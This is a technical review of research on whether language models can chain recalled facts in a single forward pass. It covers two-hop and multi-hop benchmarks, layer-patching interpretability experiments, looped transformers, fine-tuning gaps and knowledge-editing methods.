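The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are more uncertain because Google does not let users switch off its reasoning. To work around this, the tester started the model's answer for it, capped the answer at 20 tokens, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, and the tester put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent. One reason to doubt that it did is that Gemini scored at or barely above chance on four-hop questions, where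 hidden written reasoning should have helped a great deal.

The four-hop result is also informative in itself. A two-hop question requires one combination and a three-hop question two. If each combination succeeded independently 60 percent of the time, Gemini would answer 36 percent of three-hop questions, close to the 34 percent it achieved:

0.60² = 0.36

The same reasoning predicts 22 percent accuracy on four-hop questions (0.60³), but no model tested was clearly above chance on them. Questions of different lengths are not perfectly comparable, but a limit on the number of consecutive steps would explain the drop better than a fixed risk of error at each step.

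Training experiments support the same conclusion. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The models could learn to answer without written reasoning, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Training on a curriculum reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the limit to what a model is exposed to during pretraining.

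Models recall two independent facts much more easily than two facts in sequence, where the second lookup depends on the first. When asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Here the model has to use the sum as a bridge entity for another lookup. Gemini answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without it, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

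On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini scored 89 percent when the answer was the sum and 36 percent when it was the element. Opus 4.5 scored about 86 percent and 7 percent, respectively. The two sets use mostly the same facts, so most of the drop must come from the extra lookup.

### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, does considerably better. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts. Each prompt included an instruction to give the final answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts by each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

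Four of the prompts form a series. The shortest starts from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model has to count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with longer and longer descriptions of it:

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
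| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Each model made 20 attempts for the first and last rows and 50 for each of the middle two. The difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be chance, but the drop from 62 to 20 percent is too large for that. Every model that can answer the third version can complete the rest of the chain, and Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop probably comes from the length of the chain.

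The post estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two or three. It describes the comparison as unsystematic, with no error bars and no filter for shortcuts. Astra probably did not see the newly written questions in training, but it may have skipped some steps. Guessing could also help, since most surnames have four to ten letters and so only about seven elements are likely. On the longer versions, guessing helped Sol little.

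The evidence for Astra is therefore weaker than the evidence for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison of scores. Still, a rise from 0 to 70 percent on the same question is hard to attribute to guessing. According to the post, the model's looped design may give it more chances to look up a fact, because information passes through some layers more than once.

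### Two-hop questions about facts in the prompt

Combining facts can be difficult even when the model does not have to recall them. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested this with facts given in the prompt, so the results concern reasoning over supplied text, not recall from the weights. The prompt states three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and links each of three other people to someone in the first group with the same birth year. If Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of" with 1987. A random choice among the three years is right a third of the time.

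Allen-Zhu pretrained models of several designs from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. When the prompt stated a birth year directly and had no distracting text, the models could repeat the year at least 99 percent of the time. On the two-hop version, nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did better, answering about 50 percent of the questions correctly, or about a quarter after correcting for guessing.

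Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. Other wordings and other attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results.

Much larger models do not have this trouble. In the January 2026 test, Opus 4.5 also received tables in the prompt that listed every possible answer to each step. When the prompt included the question and tables several times, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. Matching entries in a table is easier than understanding sentences, but the chains were the same length. A model of this size has difficulty mainly in chaining facts that it has to recall from its weights.

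Llama 3 8B, which could join some facts in the prompt, is no larger than Allen-Zhu's biggest models. But Meta trained its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu used, and Balesni and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 8B with further training to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu's models had only pretraining, so their results may reflect how late this skill develops more than what an 8-billion-weight model can learn. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the pretraining data well before the first trillion tokens, so that a model can develop the skill while still learning most of its facts.

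## Where two-hop recall breaks inside the network

Take the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer, Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity, and his mother's name is Lula. A model that answers immediately has to combine the two facts in one pass through its layers:

1. At the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the early layers add Stevie Wonder to the hidden state.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last position, "is".
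3. The later layers look up Stevie Wonder's mother and output "Lula".

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" contains his name, so the early layers can supply facts about him. In the two-hop prompt, the network may not identify him until, say, layer 10. If only layers 4 to 8 link Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula, they have already run by then, and the model can complete the prompt only if later layers also store that fact.

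A model that writes "Stevie Wonder" before answering avoids this problem. The name becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers, including those that hold the fact about his mother. Filler tokens do not have this effect because they do not add the name to the input.

### Signs of each hop

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested for the two lookups separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 combinations of relations.

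For the first hop, they converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token probabilities and recorded the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the description to no longer refer to him, by switching either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model ignored the description, the original prompt would give that token the higher probability only half the time.

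For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more probable. They checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50 percent. These are the success rates at the best layer:

| Test | 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song switched | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation switched | 63 | 64 | 76 |
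| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The number of relation combinations with a second-hop rate above 80 percent fell as the models grew, from ten to seven to five. Some combinations worked well at every size, such as naming the president of the country with a given national anthem.

The first-hop test shows that the description changes the hidden state, but not that the model uses the name in that state. The second-hop test is causal because the researchers changed the hidden state and observed the output. But it records only the direction in which the output changed, so the effect could be too small to alter an answer.

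Yang and colleagues also counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt. For the 7B model, both succeeded on 46 percent of prompts with the song switched, compared with 25 percent by chance. But the tests had individual success rates of 71 and 64 percent, so both would succeed about 45 percent of the time even if they were unrelated. The joint figure therefore adds little evidence that the two hops are connected.

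### Moving late hidden states back to earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined when each hop happens and whether a late first hop causes failures. They tested six open models from the Llama and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion weights, on two-hop questions from Wikidata. To reduce shortcuts, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, they removed questions that a model could answer with part of the chain missing. Of the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those for which it knew both facts.

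Researchers identified the entity in a hidden state by copying the state into a separate prompt, where the model had to name and describe an entity. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered the two-hop question correctly, and at layer 12 when it failed. The final answer appeared at the last position around layer 14 in the successful cases.

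This timing fits the idea that failures come from finding the bridge too late, but it is only a correlation and does not hold in every model. The bridge appeared later in failures in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge was also detectable in the hidden states in 46 percent of both successes and failures.

The causal test is back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position from a later layer, such as layer 15.
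2. Run the same question again, and overwrite the hidden state at that position in an earlier layer, such as layer 6, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and generate an answer.

The saved information then goes through layers 7 to 15 a second time. If those layers hold the second fact, the model can now look it up. The researchers do not need to know the bridge or supply any new facts.

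Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 39 percent at the end of the description and 47 percent at the last position, compared with 57 and 58 percent in the 70B model. The weights therefore often held what the model needed for the right answer, but the ordinary pass did not use it.

These shares overstate how many failures any fixed pair of layers would repair. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs (32 × 31 / 2). With so many attempts, some successes may occur because changing the computation happens to turn a wrong answer into the right one. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

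### Facts stored in two places

If later layers need their own copy of a fact, training should create that copy only when it is useful. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using eight-layer transformers trained from scratch. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained all 40,000 facts, but the two-hop examples used only 95 percent of them.

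In one run with 7.2 two-hop examples for each of these facts, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had scored no higher than 9.2 percent on new combinations of the same facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect. Researchers call such delayed improvement grokking. On combinations of the other 5 percent of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

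The familiar facts did not always require very long training. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, accuracy reached 96.7 percent before the model had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not speed up learning in this way.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two solutions. A model that memorizes every training example must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations. A model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in total. The model memorizes first, but training eventually moves it to the smaller solution, partly because of weight decay. A higher ratio of two-hop examples gives a memorizing model more to store, so the change comes sooner.

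They then swapped hidden states between runs to see which ones affected the answer. The bridge was readable at layer 5 throughout grokking, but at first it had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as accuracy on new combinations rose, which is causal evidence that the model came to use the bridge.

According to their account, the layers above the fifth gradually acquire a second copy of the facts that serve as a second hop in training, while facts that appear only on their own remain in the lower layers. A comparison task supports this. When the same kind of model learned to compare two entities, such as by age, it also succeeded with facts it had never used in comparisons. Both names are in the question, so the lower layers can look up both facts at once. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were similarly much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using one fact to look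 up another.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how much of this depends on grokking. In its experiments, even models that had not grokked followed the same path on familiar kinds of data, and longer training mainly brought memorized facts into that path.

### The second fact matters more than the first

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested mixed chains in a similar artificial world. Their model eventually succeeded if the second fact had been part of a two-hop example, even when the first never had. It failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own.

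Zhang and colleagues attribute failures of two-hop recall to what upper layers learn from single facts. When a model trains on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula", the lower layers can already retrieve Lula, and the upper layers only have to turn that into an output. So the upper layers aren't trained to start from Stevie Wonder and find his mother. As correlational evidence, the researchers show that a linear function predicts the final hidden state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions.

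They also continued training only the upper layers on the facts the model had failed to combine, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states and including no two-hop examples. Accuracy on those combinations rose substantially, which is causal evidence that the upper layers had lacked the second lookup.

The same pattern may partly explain why Llama 3 8B, in experiments by Balesni and colleagues, could sometimes go from an invented fact to a real one but not from one invented fact to another. A well-known fact, such as who created Scala, was probably the second step in many chains in the pretraining text, whereas a newly invented fact never was. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports a similar failure with biographies. A model could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but almost always failed to give "the birthday of X's friend"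 for people left out of two-hop training.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether large models usually work through the hops in order. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, using only those where the model correctly answered both the full question and each fact in the chain. They used Biran and colleagues' method to find the first layer at which each entity became readable.

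If the model follows the chain, the first bridge should appear before the final answer. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6. Among questions where both were readable, the answer came first in 37 percent of two-hop cases, 46 percent of three-hop cases and 70 percent of four-hop cases.

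Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers at the last position recall likely answers directly from the surrounding words, and later attention layers select among them. If so, the model can have a candidate answer before it has worked through both hops. On this view, back-patching helps because it strengthens early recall of the answer, and written reasoning helps because writing the bridge's name adds useful context. Back-patching alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on facts missing from later layers.

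The order in which entities become readable is only correlational evidence, and the measurement is noisy in early layers. The method can produce the name of a common country or city by chance, and that name may also be the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the reversal in Llama 3 remained, but one version of this filter reduced the gap to 0.2 layers. GPT-J's averages for four-hop questions showed no reversal between the first bridge and the answer.

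They also tested causal effects by replacing individual hidden states with states from a run with a corrupted subject. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more. An early answer can therefore influence the output, but its presence does not show that a model skipped the chain.

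The early-then-late sequence still reasonably describes one common way models answer two-hop questions, but it is less reliable as an account of every correct answer, especially on longer questions. Requiring a model to know every fact in the chain does not rule out shortcuts, so some of the early answers may come from the direct associations that Biran and colleagues tried to filter out.

### Running the same layers twice

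If the later layers lack a fact that the early layers hold, one remedy is to run the same layers again. A looped transformer does this by passing its hidden states through one stack of layers two or more times. The first pass can find Stevie Wonder, and the second can use the same weights to find Lula.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by making the first four and last four layers share their weights. The model slowly learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that weight sharing lets a looped model combine such facts. Because changing the architecture changed the result, these experiments are causal evidence for the storage explanation.

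However, looping is not always enough. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two artificial worlds with 500 entities each. The model learned all the single facts in both worlds but saw two-hop examples from only one. It correctly answered 71.1 percent of new two-hop questions about that world and 8.3 percent of those about the other.

After the first pass, the model gave the correct bridge a probability of nearly 100 percent in both worlds. It also recalled each fact on its own in one pass. The remaining problem was the form in which the bridge entered the second pass. In a single-fact question, the name enters as its token embedding, the vector that represents the token at the bottom of the network. The second pass received a hidden state whose cosine similarity to that embedding was only about 0.3 (identical directions would give 1).

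Fu and colleagues then mixed the embedding of the predicted bridge into that hidden state between the two passes, without further training. Accuracy on the second world rose to 25.9 percent when the embedding made up 10 percent of the mix, and approached 100 percent when it made up about half. This intervention shows that the failure came from the form in which the bridge was represented. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that a related swap about doubled two-hop accuracy on newly trained facts in Qwen2.5.

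The amount of two-hop training also matters. The looped models that succeeded without such a swap were trained on roughly 7 to 13 two-hop examples per single fact, while Fu and colleagues' model was trained on two for each fact in the first world.

### Handing over the bridge as a token

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used the same two-world task but wrote the facts as simple sentences. In their format, the example would be:

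- Single fact: "Superstition 's singer is Stevie Wonder ."
- Two-hop fact: "Superstition 's singer 's mother is Lula ."

Earlier experiments of this kind usually trained models to predict only the answer. Language models learn to predict every token, so Zhang and Chen compared the two kinds of training. On two-hop questions about the second world, a standard eight-layer model, a looped model and DiscoLoop, the design that Fu and colleagues built from their findings, never scored above 1.2 percent with either kind. Zhang and Chen give a different reason for each:

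| Model | Proposed reason for failure |
|---|---|
| Standard | The second lookup uses different layers, which need their own copy of the fact |
| Looped | The second pass receives the bridge as a hidden state instead of a token embedding |
| DiscoLoop | The second pass can copy an answer from the first pass instead of looking it up |

The DiscoLoop result conflicts with the nearly perfect accuracy that Fu and colleagues report. Zhang and Chen obtained 97 and 100 percent accuracy in two runs on the simpler format, which has no function words, after they stopped the answer position from receiving its own first-pass prediction. They do not know which difference in training settings lets the original version avoid copying.

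The paper's own looped models, called Baton, pass the bridge on in a separate slot. After the first pass, the model converts its prediction for the bridge into a token embedding and writes it to the slot. If the model is confident that the bridge is Stevie Wonder, the slot contains almost exactly the embedding of his name. In the second pass, the answer position reads the slot much as it would read a name in a single-fact sentence, and uses the same weights to find his mother. The answer position cannot read a slot that contains its own earlier answer.

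When training covered only the answers, two of the three Baton variants reached 99 to 100 percent on the second world. In one of those two, Zhang and Chen replaced the embedding in the slot with a hidden state and retrained the model. Accuracy peaked at 2 percent, although the first pass still predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9 percent of questions. Like the mixing test, this result is causal evidence that the form of the bridge matters.

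Training on every token creates a further conflict. After "Superstition 's singer 's", the simplest Baton variant, Baton-H, has to compute "Stevie Wonder" for the slot, but it is also trained to predict the next word, "mother". Its accuracy on the second world stayed at zero. When the researchers removed this one training target, accuracy peaked at 93 percent on average but later fell to 6 percent.

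### How a model can lose the second hop

Another variant, Baton-Q<sub>0</sub>, computes the bridge in separate hidden states that have no next word to predict. With training on every token, its accuracy on the second world peaked at 78 percent on average and then fell to 49 percent, with final scores ranging from 14 to 86 percent across six runs. With training on answers only, its accuracy stayed near 99 percent.

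At the end of training, the model still answered every single-fact question about the second world, so it had not forgotten the facts. In 17 of 18 runs with different versions of the next-word targets, the first pass still found the right bridge for 86 to 100 percent of the two-hop questions. Writing the correct bridge into the slot raised two-hop accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Zhang and Chen therefore attribute most of the decline to the second lookup.

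They also changed the training targets to look for the cause. The training data contain only some of the possible two-hop questions, so a model can lower its error by memorizing which relation happens to follow each description. To make this memorization useless, they trained the model to give every possible relation the same probability. Accuracy still declined, ending at 58 percent. When they also removed the target for the word after the description ("mother" in the example), accuracy stayed at 99 percent.

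In that version of the experiment, the model therefore loses the second hop because it learns to predict how the sentence continues after the bridge. With ordinary targets, removing the same word raised the final score only from 49 to 61 percent, so other targets contribute too. Zhang and Chen do not know how these targets change the second lookup.

The Baton models have only 3.4 million weights and train on one sentence pattern, so the decline may not occur in large language models. Ordinary text does contain many phrases like "the singer's mother", where the word after "singer's" is a relation and not the singer's name. Researchers could find out whether such text weakens two-hop recall by testing a larger model on single facts and their combinations at each stage of pretraining.

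## Facts added by fine-tuning that are memorized but not used

Developers often fine-tune a model on facts that its pretraining did not cover. The model soon learns to repeat them, but it may still fail on questions that depend on them. Dai, Rao and colleagues call this the knowing-using gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026).

Balesni and colleagues had found a similar failure with invented facts. Dai and colleagues used real but obscure facts from STaRK, a collection of databases. One set of facts was about biomedicine and the other about academic research. Before any fine-tuning, they asked six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 1,000 single-fact questions from each set. The models correctly answered 4 to 5 percent of the biomedical questions and 5 to 6 percent of the academic ones, so nearly all the facts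 were new to them. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

### Chaining two facts and finding a shared item

The training data stated each fact as a single question and answer. The test questions, which never appeared in training, needed two of these facts:

| Task | Facts in training | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Embryos express the gene IGFBP3. The drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. | "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" | Mecasermin |
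| Shared item | The protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin. ALB carries the drug Propiolactone. | Which protein carries both drugs? | ALB |

For the shared-item task, the training data also included distracting facts, such as that Acitretin can cause tinnitus.

Dai and colleagues measure the gap in two ways:

accuracy gap = accuracy on the taught facts − accuracy on the test questions

time lag = training passes until the model can use the facts − training passes until it has memorized them

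The accuracy gap uses scores from the end of training. For the time lag, a model counts as able to use the facts once it answers the test question correctly after each of ten passes in a row.

In the main experiment, each model trained for 50 passes over 1,000 facts. The table shows the results for the biomedical set. Its last column comes from a patching experiment described below.

| Model | Taught facts (%) | Shared item (%) | Chaining (%) | Chaining with the best patch (%) |
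|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 79.3 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7 | 79.8 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 87.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3 | 81.5 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 79.5 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

On the academic set, chaining accuracy was 5 to 8 percent and shared-item accuracy 93 to 98 percent.

The shared-item task is easier because its answer is also the answer to each of the taught questions. A model that recalls which protein carries Acitretin can answer "ALB" without recalling anything about Propiolactone, so a high score is weak evidence that it compared the two drugs. In the chaining task, the model has to retrieve "IGFBP3" and then use it for another lookup, so "IGFBP3" itself is a wrong answer.

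To measure the lag between memorizing facts and being able to chain them, Dai and colleagues taught four of the models the facts for one test question at a time. With LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, the models memorized the facts after an average of about 10 passes and could chain them about 5 or 6 passes later. But these averages cover only the runs that reached each stage, and after 30 passes the models answered only about a third of the chaining questions correctly. Training all the weights raised that share to about 60 percent for the Qwen models but made no difference for the Llama models.

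### Self-patching

A model that fails a chaining question may still have retrieved the first fact somewhere in its layers. Dai and colleagues looked for that fact with a procedure called self-patching. Like back-patching, it copies a hidden state from one layer (the source) into another (the target) during a second run on the same question. Self-patching tries every pair of source and target layers, while back-patching only copies from later layers to earlier ones. They apply it to the head entity, the item that starts the chain ("embryo" in the example).

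A 28-layer model has 784 pairs of layers (28 × 28), including 28 in which source and target are the same and nothing changes.

Self-patching raised chaining accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 across the two sets of facts, counting a question as recovered if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. The most effective pairs had targets in the middle layers and sources in either an early or a late group of layers. The early group is surprising because, if the model simply found the bridge entity too late, only moves from later layers should help.

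Dai and colleagues also repeated the procedure during training. In runs where the model eventually learned to chain the facts, they tested it just after it had memorized them. At that point, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 12 percent of questions correctly without patching, and Qwen2.5 7B only 5 percent. Moving the hidden state between at least one pair of layers already fully restored the answer in 73 percent of these runs for Llama and 63 percent for Qwen. The number of layer pairs that worked then grew until the model no longer needed a patch. In unsuccessful runs, it stopped growing too early. Dai and colleagues suggest that once the model can repeat the facts, training has almost no error left to correct, so it does little to move the information into the layers where it is needed.

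They conclude that the fact was present but in the wrong layers. The main scores are weaker evidence for this than they look because each question gets hundreds of attempts and, as with back-patching, some will succeed by chance.

A control experiment shows that this happens. Dai and colleagues copied in the head entity's hidden state from an unrelated question, which cannot contain the needed fact. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 1.5B still rose from 7.8 to 15.0 percent, so the unrelated patches repaired about 8 percent of its errors:

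(15.0 − 7.8) / (100 − 7.8) ≈ 0.08

Self-patching repaired 39 percent, but the comparison is unfair. The unrelated hidden state was only copied into the layer it came from, which allows 28 attempts per question instead of 784. If attempts succeeded independently, 28 times as many would repair about 90 percent of the errors:

1 − 0.92²⁸ ≈ 0.90

The real figure would be much lower because neighboring layers behave alike, but the experiment does not show that it would be below 39 percent.

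Two other controls are more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5 7B had memorized the facts but never learned to chain them, patching the head entity succeeded in 64 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for a random position in the question. Dai and colleagues also copied the hidden state for "embryo" from the single-fact question about which gene embryos express into the chaining question. Largely the same layer pairs worked, with a correlation of 0.80. The model answers the single-fact question correctly, so its hidden state there probably carries the fact.

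A stricter test would choose one layer pair on some questions and apply it to others. The evidence so far supports misplaced information as one cause of the failures but doesn't show how many it explains. Even with the best pair, about half or more of the chaining questions were still answered incorrectly. The second fact may be the obstacle in many of these, because it appeared only on its own in training, and Zhang and colleagues found that their small models always failed to combine facts in that situation.

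### Layer-wise self-distillation

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, layer-wise self-distillation, which adds a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × ‖h<sub>middle</sub> − h<sub>late</sub>‖² / ‖h<sub>late</sub>‖²

Here h<sub>middle</sub> is the head entity's hidden state halfway through the network, and h<sub>late</sub> is the state three-quarters of the way through. In a 36-layer model, these are layers 18 and 27. Training treats the late state as a fixed target, so the new term only pulls the middle state toward it, with a strength set by λ. The training data still contain only single facts, and the finished model needs no patching.

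With λ = 1, chaining accuracy changed as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With self-distillation (%) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6 | 18.7 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9 | 10.6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 15.7 | 19 |

All 12 runs beat the matching run without the extra term, and the models still recalled about 98 percent of the taught facts. This result avoids the main weakness of self-patching, because Dai and colleagues did not choose layers separately for each question. They did pick the layer pair using Qwen2.5 3B's scores on the test questions, but they used the same relative depths for the other models. The models still answered more than four-fifths of the chaining questions incorrectly.

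In pilot runs, pulling layer 18 of Qwen2.5 3B toward the earlier layer 11 also raised accuracy, from 10.2 to 15.9 percent. The benefit may therefore come from making the entity's hidden states more alike across layers, and not specifically from moving information from later layers to earlier ones.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested self-distillation in a different setting, where fine-tuning replaced one fact and each question required combining the new fact with one the model already knew. On 213 such questions, self-distillation scored 23, 11 and 25 percent in three models, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 30 percent in each. Self-distillation also did more damage to unrelated knowledge. Of the unrelated questions Llama 3 8B could answer before training, it still answered 65 percent after ordinary fine-tuning but only 7 percent after self-distillation. Dai and colleagues did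 not report a test of this kind.

The paper offers another explanation, that fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a word without changing what the model associates with a description. After training on the false statement that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. After training on the statement that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country of citizenship. At layer 24, the hidden state for such descriptions was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 percent afterward.

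The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, pulls the hidden state for a phrase like "gelato's country of origin" toward the original model's hidden state for "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal". A second term keeps the hidden states for descriptions of other foods where they were. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 62 to 71 percent, above the 51 to 54 percent the models scored on the same chains with their original facts. Under stricter scoring, which rejects answers that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, accuracy was 45 to 53 percent. On the mixed chains that Balesni and colleagues designed, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 percent, compared with 67 percent when the question named the bridge entity.

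These results do not refute Dai and colleagues, because LEGIBLE's main tests pair a new fact with a familiar one. In the Mecasermin example, both facts are new, and a better representation of IGFBP3 would not necessarily help the model find a drug it has just learned about.

### Consequences of edited facts

Researchers can also change a fact by editing the weights directly. ROME, a well-known method, changes one matrix W in one MLP. Let k be the vector that enters this matrix when the model reads the subject's name, and v the output that makes the model say the new answer. In simplified form, the edited matrix is:

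W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the edited weight matrix W′ by the subject's vector k gives exactly v. Inputs unlike k produce almost the same output as before, which protects other facts. But the edit has little effect if a question involves the subject only as a bridge entity it doesn't name, and k never reaches the edited layer.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edited model also changes its answers to questions that follow from the edit. For example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. After edits with ROME, GPT-J recalled 88 percent of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4 percent of the questions that required combining two to four facts. Before the edits, it had correctly answered 40.5 percent of those questions using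 the original facts. With MEMIT, a related method, it recalled 96 percent of the new facts and correctly answered 7.0 percent of these multi-fact questions. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the benchmark's 3,000 standard answers became wrong if all the edits applied together. This doesn't affect the scores above, which come from editing the facts for one question at a time.

The depth of the edit matters. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME on different layers of GPT-J and edited either the first or the second fact in a two-hop question:

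| Edited layers | First fact, asked directly (%) | Two-hop question (%) | Second fact, asked directly (%) | Two-hop question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| Layer 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Late edits are unreliable even when the question asks for the fact directly, so dividing two-hop accuracy by direct accuracy gives a fairer measure. This ratio rises from 5 percent at layer 5 to 36 percent at layer 20 for the second fact, but falls from 31 to 10 percent for the first. This is consistent with the idea that the network needs the first fact in early layers and the second in late ones.

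Writing the fact into six layers may not solve the problem as well as it seems to, because part of the improvement may be overuse of the new answer. The entire gain over layer 5 comes from edits to the second fact, where the right answer is the word the edit has just taught. A heavily edited model tends to say that word where it doesn't belong. On a separate test, the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the true answer dropped from 76 to 17 percent.

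RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tests a wider range of consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then:

- name Prince as Carminowe's sibling;
- give Carminowe's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings;
- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
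- name him as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name;
- still list Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson;
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

Weight-editing methods averaged 38 to 66 percent across these tests, even though Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer beforehand. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better, beating ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. As with the reversal curse, the models could often use a fact in the prompt when they could not use the same fact stored in their weights.

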